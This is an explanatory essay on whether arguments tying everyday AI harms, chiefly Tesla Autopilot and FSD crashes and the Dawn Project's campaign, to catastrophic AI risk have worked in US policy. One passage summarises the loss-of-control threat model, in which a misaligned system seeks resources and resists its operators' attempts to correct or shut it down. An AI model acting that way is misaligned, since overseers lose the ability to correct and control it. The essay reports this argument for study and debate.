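# Linking Everyday AI Harms to Catastrophic Risk in Policy Arguments, and Whether It Worked

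## What it means to link everyday harm with catastrophic risk

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) point to two kinds of danger. Near-term harm is injury or loss that AI products already cause, such as a vehicle crash or a chatbot's harm to a child. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or vast damage, which several laws define with numerical thresholds. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A linked argument uses both near-term harm and catastrophic risk to support a policy. Advocates of linking expect it to win more support for regulation. Some critics expect talk of extinction to distract from people AI products hurt today, and others expect combining the two to make both less credible.

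Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The paper uses "existential" mainly to mean extinction, a narrower sense than the one above. The distinction matters in practice because a legislature can act against a catastrophic danger without taking any view on extinction. For example, an attack with an AI-designed pathogen could kill a million people without threatening the species.

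### A crash and a loss of control

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is driver-assistance software that steers and brakes while a human must keep watching. McGee had bent down to pick up his phone when the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet and the young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was gravely injured.

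A Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, DW reported. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, the jurors reasoned that the software had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and had then failed to warn him that the road was ending. They assigned Tesla 33% of the blame. The verdict is still in dispute. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw it out or reduce the punitive damages.

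Many AI researchers worry about losing control of AI systems. This has not happened, so the argument that it could relies on a chain of reasoning, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps. Developers give a system a goal that does not quite match what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Continuing to run and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so the system is likely to pursue both. It may also improve its own abilities, perhaps quickly. When its operators notice the mistake and try to correct the system or switch it off, it resists, and by then it can plan better than they can.

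In both cases, the firm that sells the software decides when it is ready, and the public gets it before anyone outside the firm has had to show that it is safe. Partly for this reason, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, launched a testing institute for children's AI in May 2026. "Every AI company sets its own safety bar," it writes on the institute's website, adding that there is no broadly accepted standard for "safe" AI and that regulators are slow to supply one.

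Cars do have a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but much of what it does about driver assistance comes after a crash. Over the past decade it has opened 46 special crash investigations into Teslas using driver-assistance or self-driving technology, more than a dozen of them into crashes that killed someone, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). It has also investigated why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. Outsiders see less still. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, drew their count from federal records with redactions. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more ambitious driving software.)

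The differences are larger. A car that fails kills people in or near it, and the maker can then change the software. WBHM's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* notes that Tesla has vastly improved its technology since 2019. Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity probably gets one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system. In the United States, no regulator has had decades of authority over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), as NHTSA has had over cars.

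The evidence also differs, because investigators can examine an everyday harm after it happens but not a catastrophe that is only forecast. In June 2026 a Tesla using an automated driving feature ran into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman. Within a month federal investigators reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). An advocate who had cited the crash in June as a failure of AI would have had to withdraw the example in July. For forecasts of losing control of AI, researchers can test current models for warning signs, but the step from those signs to a catastrophe remains an inference.

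### Five ways to make the link

Advocates join the two dangers in different ways, and each way has its own weak point.

| Kind of link | What the advocate does | Example | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Borrows a safeguard from an ordinary product | "AI needs independent crash tests, as cars do." | Testers may be unable to stage the hazard |
| Evidence | Treats today's failure as a sign of what a stronger system would do | "If a firm cannot make its software stop for a child, it cannot control a superintelligence." | The two failures may have different causes |
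| Sequence | Starts with present harm, then raises the larger danger | A witness describes a teenager's death before turning to extinction. | The audience may act on the first half only |
| Coalition | Gathers groups with different worries behind one demand | A parents' group and an extinction-risk group both call for outside testing. | The shared demand may be too vague to become law |
| Statute | Puts both dangers under one law | One act sets duties for children's chatbots and for frontier models. | Opponents of either half may block the whole |

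The analogy between AI testing and car crash tests is appealing. Duffy, in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, credits independent crash tests since the mid-1990s with prompting design changes that have saved thousands of lives a year. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* extends the comparison to medicines, toys and toothbrushes. Common Sense Media's institute applies the analogy to chatbots that children use, where it fits fairly well because a tester can pose as a teenager, record the answers and repeat the exercise after each update. It is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because nobody can let a model escape human control to see what happens, the way an engineer can drive a car into a wall. Tests of dangerous abilities are the nearest substitute, but they don't measure the event itself.

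The evidence link requires stronger factual support. In Key Largo a man stopped watching the road, and the jury found that the product had made it easier for him to do so. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about a system that only helps the driver. The crash is good evidence about how a firm designs and markets software, and about what happens when people trust software too much. But it involved nothing like a machine pursuing a goal against its operators, so it is poor evidence that a more capable system would seek power. An advocate can make the argument about firms without the one about machines, though the two are easily conflated in a short advertisement or a two-minute answer to a senator.

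Members of a coalition do not need to share such a theory. They only need to want the same rule, and they may privately think each other's fears are misplaced. A statute that covers both everyday harms and catastrophic risks also does not prove that anyone accepted a linked argument, because legislators often combine unrelated matters for convenience.

### Three rival predictions

Supporters and critics of linking make claims that observation could bear out or refute.

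One prediction is that linking the two widens support. If so, more people should back a policy after hearing a linked argument than after hearing only about near-term harm or only about catastrophe. In a legislature, a joint bill should attract sponsors whom neither group of advocates could have won alone.

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, near-term harm. If it is true, then as talk of extinction grows, concern about bias, fraud or unsafe products should fall, or grow more slowly than it otherwise would, and so should the money and legislative time devoted to them. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a moderate version of this argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risk seriously, but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already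 need governing.

The remaining prediction is that people who would accept a complaint about unsafe cars on its own will be less willing to accept it once someone ties it to human extinction. The complaint about cars could also make the warning about extinction less credible, if listeners who dislike one cause come to see the other as part of the same political package. Opponents have an incentive to add to these doubts by answering only the least plausible claim.

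More than one of these can be true, because they may hold for different audiences. A voter can grow more worried about both everyday harms and catastrophic risks, while an advocacy group with a single lobbyist has to choose which meeting to attend. Survey experiments, such as those from the University of Zurich, can detect changes in individual opinion but cannot show how a foundation divides its grants or how a committee schedules its time. Showing headlines about extinction to some people and not others is a fair test of whether those headlines distract from near-term harms, but it cannot establish whether a linked message persuades better than a message about near-term harm alone.

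### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics of existential-risk talk have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, especially during a 2023 press dispute, and have seldom spelled out its steps. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026 so that they could check each step. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the analysis does not come from a neutral source.

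Their first premise is that public discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
- it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at future systems.

The second premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises hold. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

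Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the rise in fear. Executives are prominent too, and some signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, as did academics, politicians and people from civil society. Tobacco and energy executives gained similar access to policymakers, usually while playing risks down, which suggests that wealth and existing power account for most of executives' influence.

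There is little evidence either way on how companies frame AI risks. Swoboda and colleagues offer two anecdotes. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the biased and inaccurate output of the company's image generator "unacceptable", and a whistleblower complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements kept staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A systematic count of what companies tell legislators would be stronger evidence. As for politicians, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

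Every part of the first premise is therefore empirical, and the causal parts are the weakest. The second premise is also empirical, although it looks like a point of logic, because it depends on whether attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it generally does, but they concede some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased training data helps with discrimination but may do nothing to prevent extinction. They also allow that a company could distract the public by talking only about future systems and belittling present harm.

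Swoboda and colleagues' critique leaves two questions open. The first is whether distraction happens in some way outside the list of four, such as a funder moving its grants. A conclusion can be true even when a premise offered for it lacks support. They partly answer this with direct evidence, citing steady or rising search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for groups that work on it, but general growth in interest in AI could hide a modest loss. The second is a value question about how much attention each danger deserves. AlgorithmWatch calls attention "outsized", which assumes an answer, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction will disagree about that answer however good the data become.

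### From coverage to law

Uptake is what an audience does with an argument, and it can be roughly ranked in five levels. The lowest is coverage, when journalists report the argument. Next is concern, when people say, when asked, that they are worried. The third is salience, which is how high people rank the issue against others. A person can be very worried about AI and still vote based on food prices. The fourth is bill text, when a legislator writes the idea into a proposal, and the highest is enacted law. A message test, which shows people competing messages and measures which they find most persuasive, provides little evidence about any level above concern.

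An argument can influence legislation without becoming a priority for voters, since legislators sometimes write detailed bills on subjects that few voters rank highly. It may also receive heavy coverage without changing public opinion. An argument that gains attention can even prompt proposals that work against its advocates. After the Key Largo verdict, Florida senator Tom Leek proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but the bill stalled in committee in March 2026. At the federal level, the equivalent danger for advocates is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Such a law may include a carve-out that exempts one group of state laws, such as those on child safety.

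Even when a law gives advocates what they asked for, their argument may not be the reason it passed. A new product can alarm campaigners and legislators independently in the same month, as ChatGPT did. A lawsuit or a widely reported death may have won votes that a campaign later claims credit for, or the sponsor may have drafted the bill before the campaign began. The case for influence is stronger when a bill contains a provision that only the campaign had proposed, when sponsors who had opposed the idea explain publicly why they changed their minds, or when a similar legislature that never heard the argument does nothing. Without such evidence, a law passing after a campaign shows only that the campaign could have influenced it.

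## The Dawn Project's campaign against Tesla's self-driving software

In April 2022 Dan O'Dowd, a software executive from Santa Barbara, California, entered the US Senate race to "make computers safe for humanity". His first proposal was to ban Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) from public roads. O'Dowd founded Green Hills Software in 1982 and still runs it. The company writes operating systems for military aircraft and other machines in which a software failure can kill. In 2021 he founded the Dawn Project, the advocacy group that continued the campaign against FSD after the election.

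In his launch statement, reproduced in AutoConnectedCar's *Telsa’s Full-Self Driving Software Malfunctions Reports Dan O’Dowd* (2022), Dan O'Dowd called Tesla's software the "first danger" he was tackling. The larger danger, he thought, was that hackers could turn the software in power grids, hospitals and millions of connected cars into weapons of mass destruction. He linked the two dangers seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

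### From a missed stop sign to a dead power grid

O'Dowd set out his reasoning at length in an interview for Vice's *The Billionaire Running for US Senate to Ban Elon Musk’s Self-Driving Cars*. It has six steps:

1. Tesla's software often makes serious mistakes. The Dawn Project put the rate at one malfunction every eight minutes of city driving.
2. The mistakes come from the way Tesla works. In October 2021 it withdrew a new version after cars braked for no reason, fixed the bug within hours and shipped the repair the next morning. O'Dowd would have tested the brakes for weeks, in Alaskan cold, desert heat and mountain air.
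3. Much of the software that runs power grids, water plants, dams and hospitals is just as unreliable, and its makers never meant it for systems on which lives depend.
4. These systems connect to the internet, so a hostile state can use their bugs to shut them down.
5. Without electricity, fuel pumps, phones and water treatment stop too. Society goes back to about 1820, and people die in huge numbers.
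6. Government should therefore hold life-critical software to rules at least as strict as those for aircraft, starting with Tesla, the "poster child" for bad software.

He has since added to the fifth step in a podcast interview, which TWiT's *How Dan O'Dowd Designs Software That "Never Fails"* summarises. He warned that a long power cut could cause mass starvation, and pointed out that Teslas run identical software and receive updates over the air, so a single exploit could affect millions of cars at once.

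The argument depends on its third step, which is the weakest. Engineers could stop a car from misreading the road and driving past a stopped school bus without closing the security hole that lets an intruder into a power station, and vice versa. The causes also differ. O'Dowd complains that Tesla changes its software too fast, but in the podcast he complains that utilities keep old software because replacing it costs too much and regulators are slow. In both cases, nobody made the owner meet a strict standard before lives came to depend on the product. That is a reasonable case for regulation, but it doesn't make a Tesla crash evidence that the grid will fail.

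The point about identical software is stronger because the everyday product could itself be used to cause the catastrophe. An attacker who controlled a whole fleet of cars could kill many people without attacking the grid.

### Chatbots, and a different kind of catastrophe

In 2024 the Dawn Project widened its target to AI in general, with full-page advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. The ads portrayed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as selling snake oil, according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn Project calls out Big Tech for selling AI snake oil*. One complaint was that ChatGPT, when asked which US states end in Y, got three of its five answers wrong. flyingpenguin's *Dawn Project Calls Out Big Tech for AI Snake Oil* quotes a passage mocking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for seeking $7 trillion to build a "super AI" when his current one could not list those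 states correctly.

The chatbots fitted the old argument because they were another kind of unreliable software that companies might put in charge of dangerous machinery. O'Dowd said that critical infrastructure should meet the security standards the government demands for nuclear systems. Argophilia, a website that covered the advertisements favourably, said a cyberattack on that infrastructure would probably cause millions of casualties.

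The catastrophe O'Dowd fears would come from software that is too poor for the jobs people give it. The computer has no goal of its own, but it breaks down or hackers take control of it. Many AI researchers fear a different loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it pursues its own goal and outplans the people trying to stop it. The Dawn Project has even ridiculed that fear. Its website compares AI developers to travelling preachers who promise paradise and add that "maybe it will exterminate everyone".

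The remedies differ too. O'Dowd wants engineers to review critical code line by line and to keep chatbots away from anything that can kill. Line-by-line review is of little use for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. Keeping a model out of power stations wouldn't reassure someone who expects a sufficiently capable system to break in. And much of the infrastructure software that alarms O'Dowd is not AI. His campaign can therefore show how an argument linking everyday harm to mass death fares in public, but it is weaker evidence about arguments that warn of a superintelligence.

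The campaign was still active in November 2025, when O'Dowd (2025) posted that a recent version of FSD had tried in four consecutive tests to speed past a police car with its emergency lights on. When Tesla began offering driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, Action Network's petition *STOP Tesla’s dangerous “Full Self-Driving” Robotaxis before more people die* cited the Dawn Project's work as proof that the software breaks the law.

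### Advertising and votes

In January 2022, O'Dowd ran his first full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*, which claimed that FSD would kill millions if it drove every car (Mihalascu, 2022, *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions*). In April he launched what he described as a multimillion-dollar television campaign. In August the Dawn Project released a video of a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins, which drew about a million views within weeks (Hetzner, 2022, *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*).

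In February 2023 the Dawn Project bought a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement for almost $600,000, according to Fortune. A national slot cost $6 million to $7 million, but the group paid less because it bought time only in certain cities, including Washington and the state capitals Sacramento, Austin, Tallahassee and Atlanta. It chose them to reach lawmakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California billionaire ramps up attack on Elon Musk’s Tesla*. A year later it spent $552,000 on two more Super Bowl advertisements, CarAdvice's *‘Boycott Tesla’* reported. O'Dowd told EV Magazine's *Tesla's Self-Driving Safety Questioned at Super Bowl* that "the politicians aren't going to move until the public moves."

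The Senate primary of June 2022 offers a rare hard measure of whether the public had moved. O'Dowd had told Vice that his votes would show other politicians what his issue was worth to them. Californians voted twice on the same seat that day, once for the last weeks of the current term and once for the six years after it, and O'Dowd stood in both contests. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* (2022) gives these results:

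| Contest | O'Dowd's votes | Share | His place | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial term | 191,531 | 2.8% | 6th | 55.0% |
| Full term | 74,916 | 1.1% | 10th | 54.1% |

Even the smaller number probably overstates support for his cause. The same voters could vote in both contests on the same day, but he received three-fifths fewer votes in the one with more candidates. This suggests that many of his partial-term voters simply wanted a Democrat other than the incumbent, Alex Padilla. Another Democratic challenger, Timothy Ursich Jr., beat him in the partial-term contest with 226,447 votes.

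The result shows that software safety was a low priority for voters. O'Dowd, who called his run an experiment, was asking people to rank it above housing, jobs and inflation. He refused to discuss those issues, arguing that nobody would care about taxes after a "cyber Armageddon". Many voters could have agreed with him about Tesla and still wanted a senator who had positions on issues such as rent. An unknown candidate with only one issue would also struggle to win votes with any argument.

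### The claim that 90% wanted a ban

The 2023 Super Bowl advertisement claimed 90% public support for a ban without giving a source. CarBuzz's *The Dawn Project Takes Another Shot At Tesla In Super Bowl Ad* traced the number to a survey Ocean State Research conducted for the campaign. The firm asked 1,021 registered voters in New York about one statement, that the law must ban from the roads any Full Self-Driving car "that would run over a child" at a crossing.

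The question presupposes that Tesla's software runs over children, which is the claim in dispute. A respondent who thought the software was excellent could still agree that a car that runs over children should be off the road, so the 90% figure does not show how many people consider the software dangerous. The responses also came from only one state, and the advertisement did not indicate who had answered.

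A more neutral question produced a much lower figure. In a 2025 survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 48% of consumers thought FSD should be illegal, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025). But nearly 90% of respondents in the same series of surveys said Tesla would be at least partly to blame for deaths in cars using the software, according to Sherwood News.

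About half of those surveyed supported the Dawn Project's main demand, which is a lot for a ban on a product already on sale. It is unclear whether the campaign caused that support. Without results for the same question from 2021, we can't tell how much opinion changed, and by 2025 people had also seen years of crash reports and heard a lot about Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

### Objections and replies

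Critics first disputed the tests. In the summer of 2022, the Dawn Project reported that a Tesla travelling at about 30 miles an hour had hit a child-sized mannequin in all three runs. Electrek (2022), a news site about electric vehicles, replied that the testers had never switched on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. In a letter of 11 August, Tesla's lawyers repeated the point, accused the group of misusing and misrepresenting the technology, and demanded the removal of the test video. The Dawn Project produced a sworn statement that the driver had activated FSD as the owner's manual instructs, and published its method and data.

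The group's better answer was a new test in October 2022, on a public road in Goleta, California. It made fifteen runs at speeds from 15 to 55 miles an hour, and the driver showed the camera that FSD was on each time. The car hit the mannequin on every run, according to a press release from The Dawn Project (2022). This largely answers Electrek's complaint. O'Dowd also invited Musk, journalists and NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, to watch a public demonstration. Still, the testers worked for a group that wanted a ban, and late in 2022 Teslarati, another site that covers Tesla, noted that nobody had replicated the summer's results.

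Another problem with the Super Bowl advertisement was that it showed several kinds of failure without giving a rate for any of them. *The dishonesty of The Dawn Project’s anti-Tesla Super Bowl ad*, written by a Tesla owner who wouldn't trust FSD either, asks whether the car failed on every attempt or once in a thousand, and how a human driver would have done. The case for a ban depends on the answers, because a film of a single failure shows only that the failure can happen.

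The second criticism concerned O'Dowd's business interests. His company, Green Hills, supplied software for a BMW electric car, and CarExpert reported that it also sells to Mobileye, which makes chips for driver-assistance systems. O'Dowd replied that Mobileye is one customer among many and that his firm does not make self-driving software. He told Vice that the biased people were critics who owned Tesla shares. CarBuzz went too far in calling Green Hills a direct rival of Tesla, but O'Dowd's denial was incomplete, since the Dawn Project's own press release described Green Hills as a supplier of operating systems and tools for automated driving. MediaPost's *Regional SB Ads Attack Tesla Self-Driving Software* noted that the 2023 advertisements apparently carried no such disclosure.

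O'Dowd's conflict of interest does not disprove a filmed collision. The conflict is greater in his argument for a federal rule requiring near-perfect software in power grids and hospitals, because such a rule could create a large market for Green Hills' products. A ban on FSD would help the company only indirectly.

The Dawn Project caused the third embarrassment itself by displaying the official seal of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, in its 2024 Super Bowl advertising. The next day the NTSB (2024) stated that it had not authorised the use of its seal and did not endorse the group's work. The group removed the seal from its video that night, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Denies Involvement with The Dawn Project's Super Bowl Ad*. The board did not dispute the advertisement's claims about Tesla, but a federal agency's public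 disavowal can damage a campaign that asks the public to trust its evidence.

### Which half of the argument the press reported

Journalists who covered O'Dowd at length reported his wider argument. Vice printed it in full, and Computer Weekly opened its article with the issue of unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. The motoring site autoevolution and O'Dowd's local paper, the Santa Barbara Independent, both explained that Tesla was only the first target.

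Coverage of the Super Bowl advertisements reached far more people but was much narrower in focus. The Los Angeles Times gave the other computer systems half a sentence. A media scholar writing in Fortune (2023) compared the 2023 advertisement with the public's earliest fears about cars, which ties it to the history of motoring rather than to cyberwar. Other outlets presented the story as a feud between O'Dowd and Musk. TechFinitive ran the headline *Meet Dan O’Dowd, Elon Musk’s least favourite billionaire*, and Futurism called him a "professional Musk-hater".

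O'Dowd mostly left the catastrophic risk out of his own advertising, so it would be unfair to blame reporters for omitting it. His first television campaign dealt entirely with Tesla. The 2023 Super Bowl advertisement showed mannequins, strollers and a stopped school bus, and gave viewers no indication that his argument also involved the power grid. The plan was to persuade people about the car first and raise the grid later, but most of the audience never heard about the grid.

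Here the near-term harm crowded out the catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The campaign also tells us less than it seems to about whether a linked argument persuades, because so few people heard one. (In 2023 other writers were using Tesla crashes for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that talk of extinction ignored people whom AI was already hurting.)

### What regulators did, and the reasons they gave

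O'Dowd claimed one clear success. Three days after the 2023 Super Bowl, NHTSA announced that Tesla would recall 362,758 cars with FSD. O'Dowd said "We have achieved our goal" of getting Tesla to acknowledge the flaws, but he called the remedy, a software update that let the cars stay on the road, "woefully inadequate".

Hetzner (2023), in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*, reports that the investigation began in August 2021, five months before the campaign's first newspaper advertisement. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of the campaign's influence than it first appears. NHTSA's stated concern was also much milder than O'Dowd's. It found that in "specific and rare circumstances" the software might break traffic laws around intersections and so raise the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in. Campaigning might have hurried the agency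 along, but nothing in its published reasons suggests this.

Later federal actions have similarly practical grounds. The table draws on Hetzner, a Xinhua report on Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), and two NHTSA notices, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) and *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

| Date | Federal action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Recall of about 60,000 Teslas | Software rolled through stops |
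| February 2023 | Recall of 362,758 | Unsafe behaviour around intersections |
| October 2024 | Investigation of about 2.4 million | Four crashes in poor visibility |
| October 2025 | Investigation of 2.88 million | 58 reports of cars running red lights or breaking other traffic laws, with 23 people injured |
| September 2026 | Audit of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | Whether Tesla had properly certified that it meets safety standards |
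| October 2026 | Review of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis | Alleged speeding in school zones |

Hacking and infrastructure are not among these reasons. In the request that preceded the 2025 investigation, Richard Blumenthal and other senators cited a rise in near-collisions, and they did not mention hacking or infrastructure either. When the Dawn Project sent NHTSA its own videos, a spokesperson told the Santa Barbara Independent that the agency had an open investigation into the software, but neither accepted nor rejected the evidence. The 2026 petition, which included three video links, shows that outsiders' footage can at least get a formal review, though the notice does not name the petitioner.

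The regulator also has its own crash data, because since 2021 it has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, Tesla reported 236 of these crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one of them, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, a Tesla turning left failed to yield to a motorcycle and three people died. Lambert had to match the reports to news stories because Tesla had redacted the software version and its description of each crash.

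These numbers make O'Dowd's argument about everyday harm more credible than it was in 2022, but they aren't a crash rate. More cars using the software for more miles would produce more reports even if the software were improving. Under the 30-second rule, the reports can also include crashes in which the driver had overridden the software. Federal investigators found that this happened in the Houston-area crash of June 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

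The Dawn Project had asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to ban Tesla's self-driving software, but the state acted on how Tesla named and marketed it. A 2022 state law forbids carmakers and dealers from marketing a driver-assistance feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. The law does not single out Tesla, which kept the name "Full Self-Driving", although CarBuzz described the law as a ban on Tesla's use of that name. The DMV had already accused Tesla of false advertising that summer. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had been deceptive, and in February 2026 it dropped a threatened suspension of Tesla's sales licence after the company stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

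Tesla's largest legal defeat had even less to do with the campaign. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs won before a Miami jury with evidence about one death and one product, Tesla's older Autopilot system. O'Dowd had told Vice in 2022 that Autopilot was "okay" as far as he knew.

The campaign's two distinctive demands were a ban on FSD until Tesla fixes its defects and aviation- or nuclear-grade rules for all software on which lives depend. Any influence on policy would most likely show up as one of these demands, but neither appears in the federal or California actions. Regulators were already pursuing the narrower complaints about red lights, inattentive drivers and misleading names, using their own evidence.

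## Self-driving crashes in the 2023 press dispute over extinction

In the spring of 2023, while the Dawn Project was campaigning against Tesla, hundreds of scientists and executives warned that AI might one day destroy humanity. Several writers responded by citing self-driving crashes as proof that the real danger came from AI already in use. Others cited crashes, sometimes the same ones, as a reason to restrain all kinds of AI.

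### Two warnings in ten weeks

The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which the experts would then audit.

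Besides extinction, the letter warned within a few lines of propaganda, job losses and the "loss of control of our civilization". Its first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of existing language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, though Bender soon became one of the campaign's sharpest critics. The letter also called on governments to establish liability for harm caused by AI, which could cover a car crash. But the pause would not have affected products already on sale, as the institute confirmed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), so Tesla could have kept its driving software on the road.

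That gap mattered because Elon Musk had signed the open letter, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. In June, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause, according to Mollman (2023) in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*.

The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. It is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers kept it short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

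The sentence leaves out near-term harm, but the organisers linked such harm to extinction in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). There, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and asked governments to "also" confront the threat to human existence.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent. The main danger it described was a "rogue human", a reckless or malicious person who could use AI to do whatever people feared from a rogue machine, and much sooner. On this argument, AI could still cause a catastrophe, and the only dispute is over where it would come from.

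### Crashes as an answer to extinction

At the end of March the journalist Edward Niedermeyer used the pause letter to criticize its most famous signatory, Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk is the A.I. threat* (2023), an article for Slate, he argued that Tesla's driving automation was the most immediate and lethal AI risk facing humanity. Musk, he wrote, was playing up a theoretical danger from chatbots and so "sidestepping" the damage his own products had done. Niedermeyer thought this misdirection worked because people have long feared that their creations will overthrow them.

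This argument gives readers good reason to doubt Musk's credibility but little reason to dismiss the risk of extinction. Hinton and Bengio had no car business to protect, and a warning can be correct even if one of the people giving it has a bad motive.

Niedermeyer feared that self-driving cars would kill people because AI would impress drivers just enough for them to stop paying attention. *The Irony in Musk's AI Distrust* (Mind Matters, 2023) reprints his conclusion, in which he expects the danger to grow as the software improves, because drivers pay less attention to a car that goes a few hundred miles between errors than to one that fails every day. He meant this as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to any AI whose work people check less often as it gets better. It therefore connects crashes to advanced AI better than the claim that self-driving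 cars and advanced AI are both simply unreliable.

*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, by Joy Buolamwini, also cites self-driving cars with faulty pedestrian tracking as a present danger. Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that AI does not need superintelligence to kill. She considered existing systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real", which makes their danger more certain but not necessarily larger.

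Julia Angwin made the fullest version of the argument on 11 October in her New York Times column *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind* (2023). She began by pointing out that NHTSA regulates a car's hardware, such as its mirrors and airbags, and the states license human drivers, but no regulator tests the software that replaces the driver. In California, a company could get a permit by declaring that it had tested its vehicles and reasonably determined that they were safe.

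Angwin then argued that many regulators "remain distracted" by the far-fetched disasters of "A.I. doomers". She cited Britain's upcoming summit on AI safety, reports that the country's AI task force was led by people worried about extinction, and bills in Congress that dealt largely with matters such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told her that doomer theories were "a distraction tactic". Angwin wanted experts in each field to test the AI used there, starting with vision and driving tests for autonomous cars.

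Angwin's column does not quite connect the missing test to the distraction she describes. The division of labour between Washington and the states, which is much older than the dispute over extinction, explains the missing test well enough on its own. None of her examples of distraction involves an official responsible for cars. She also says there was "remarkably little discussion" of present harm, but gives no count of the coverage.

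Her remedy, a driving test, would help less than it seems to. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport automation for decades, writes that a fatal crash happens in the United States about once in every 3.6 million hours of driving. A driving test would catch a car that cannot see a cyclist, but not one that makes a fatal mistake once in a million hours. Shladover would restrict each system to places where its developer has shown it to be safe, and require developers to report near misses as well as crashes. He would also require them to submit a safety case before putting cars on the road. This document lists foreseeable hazards and gives test evidence that each is under control.

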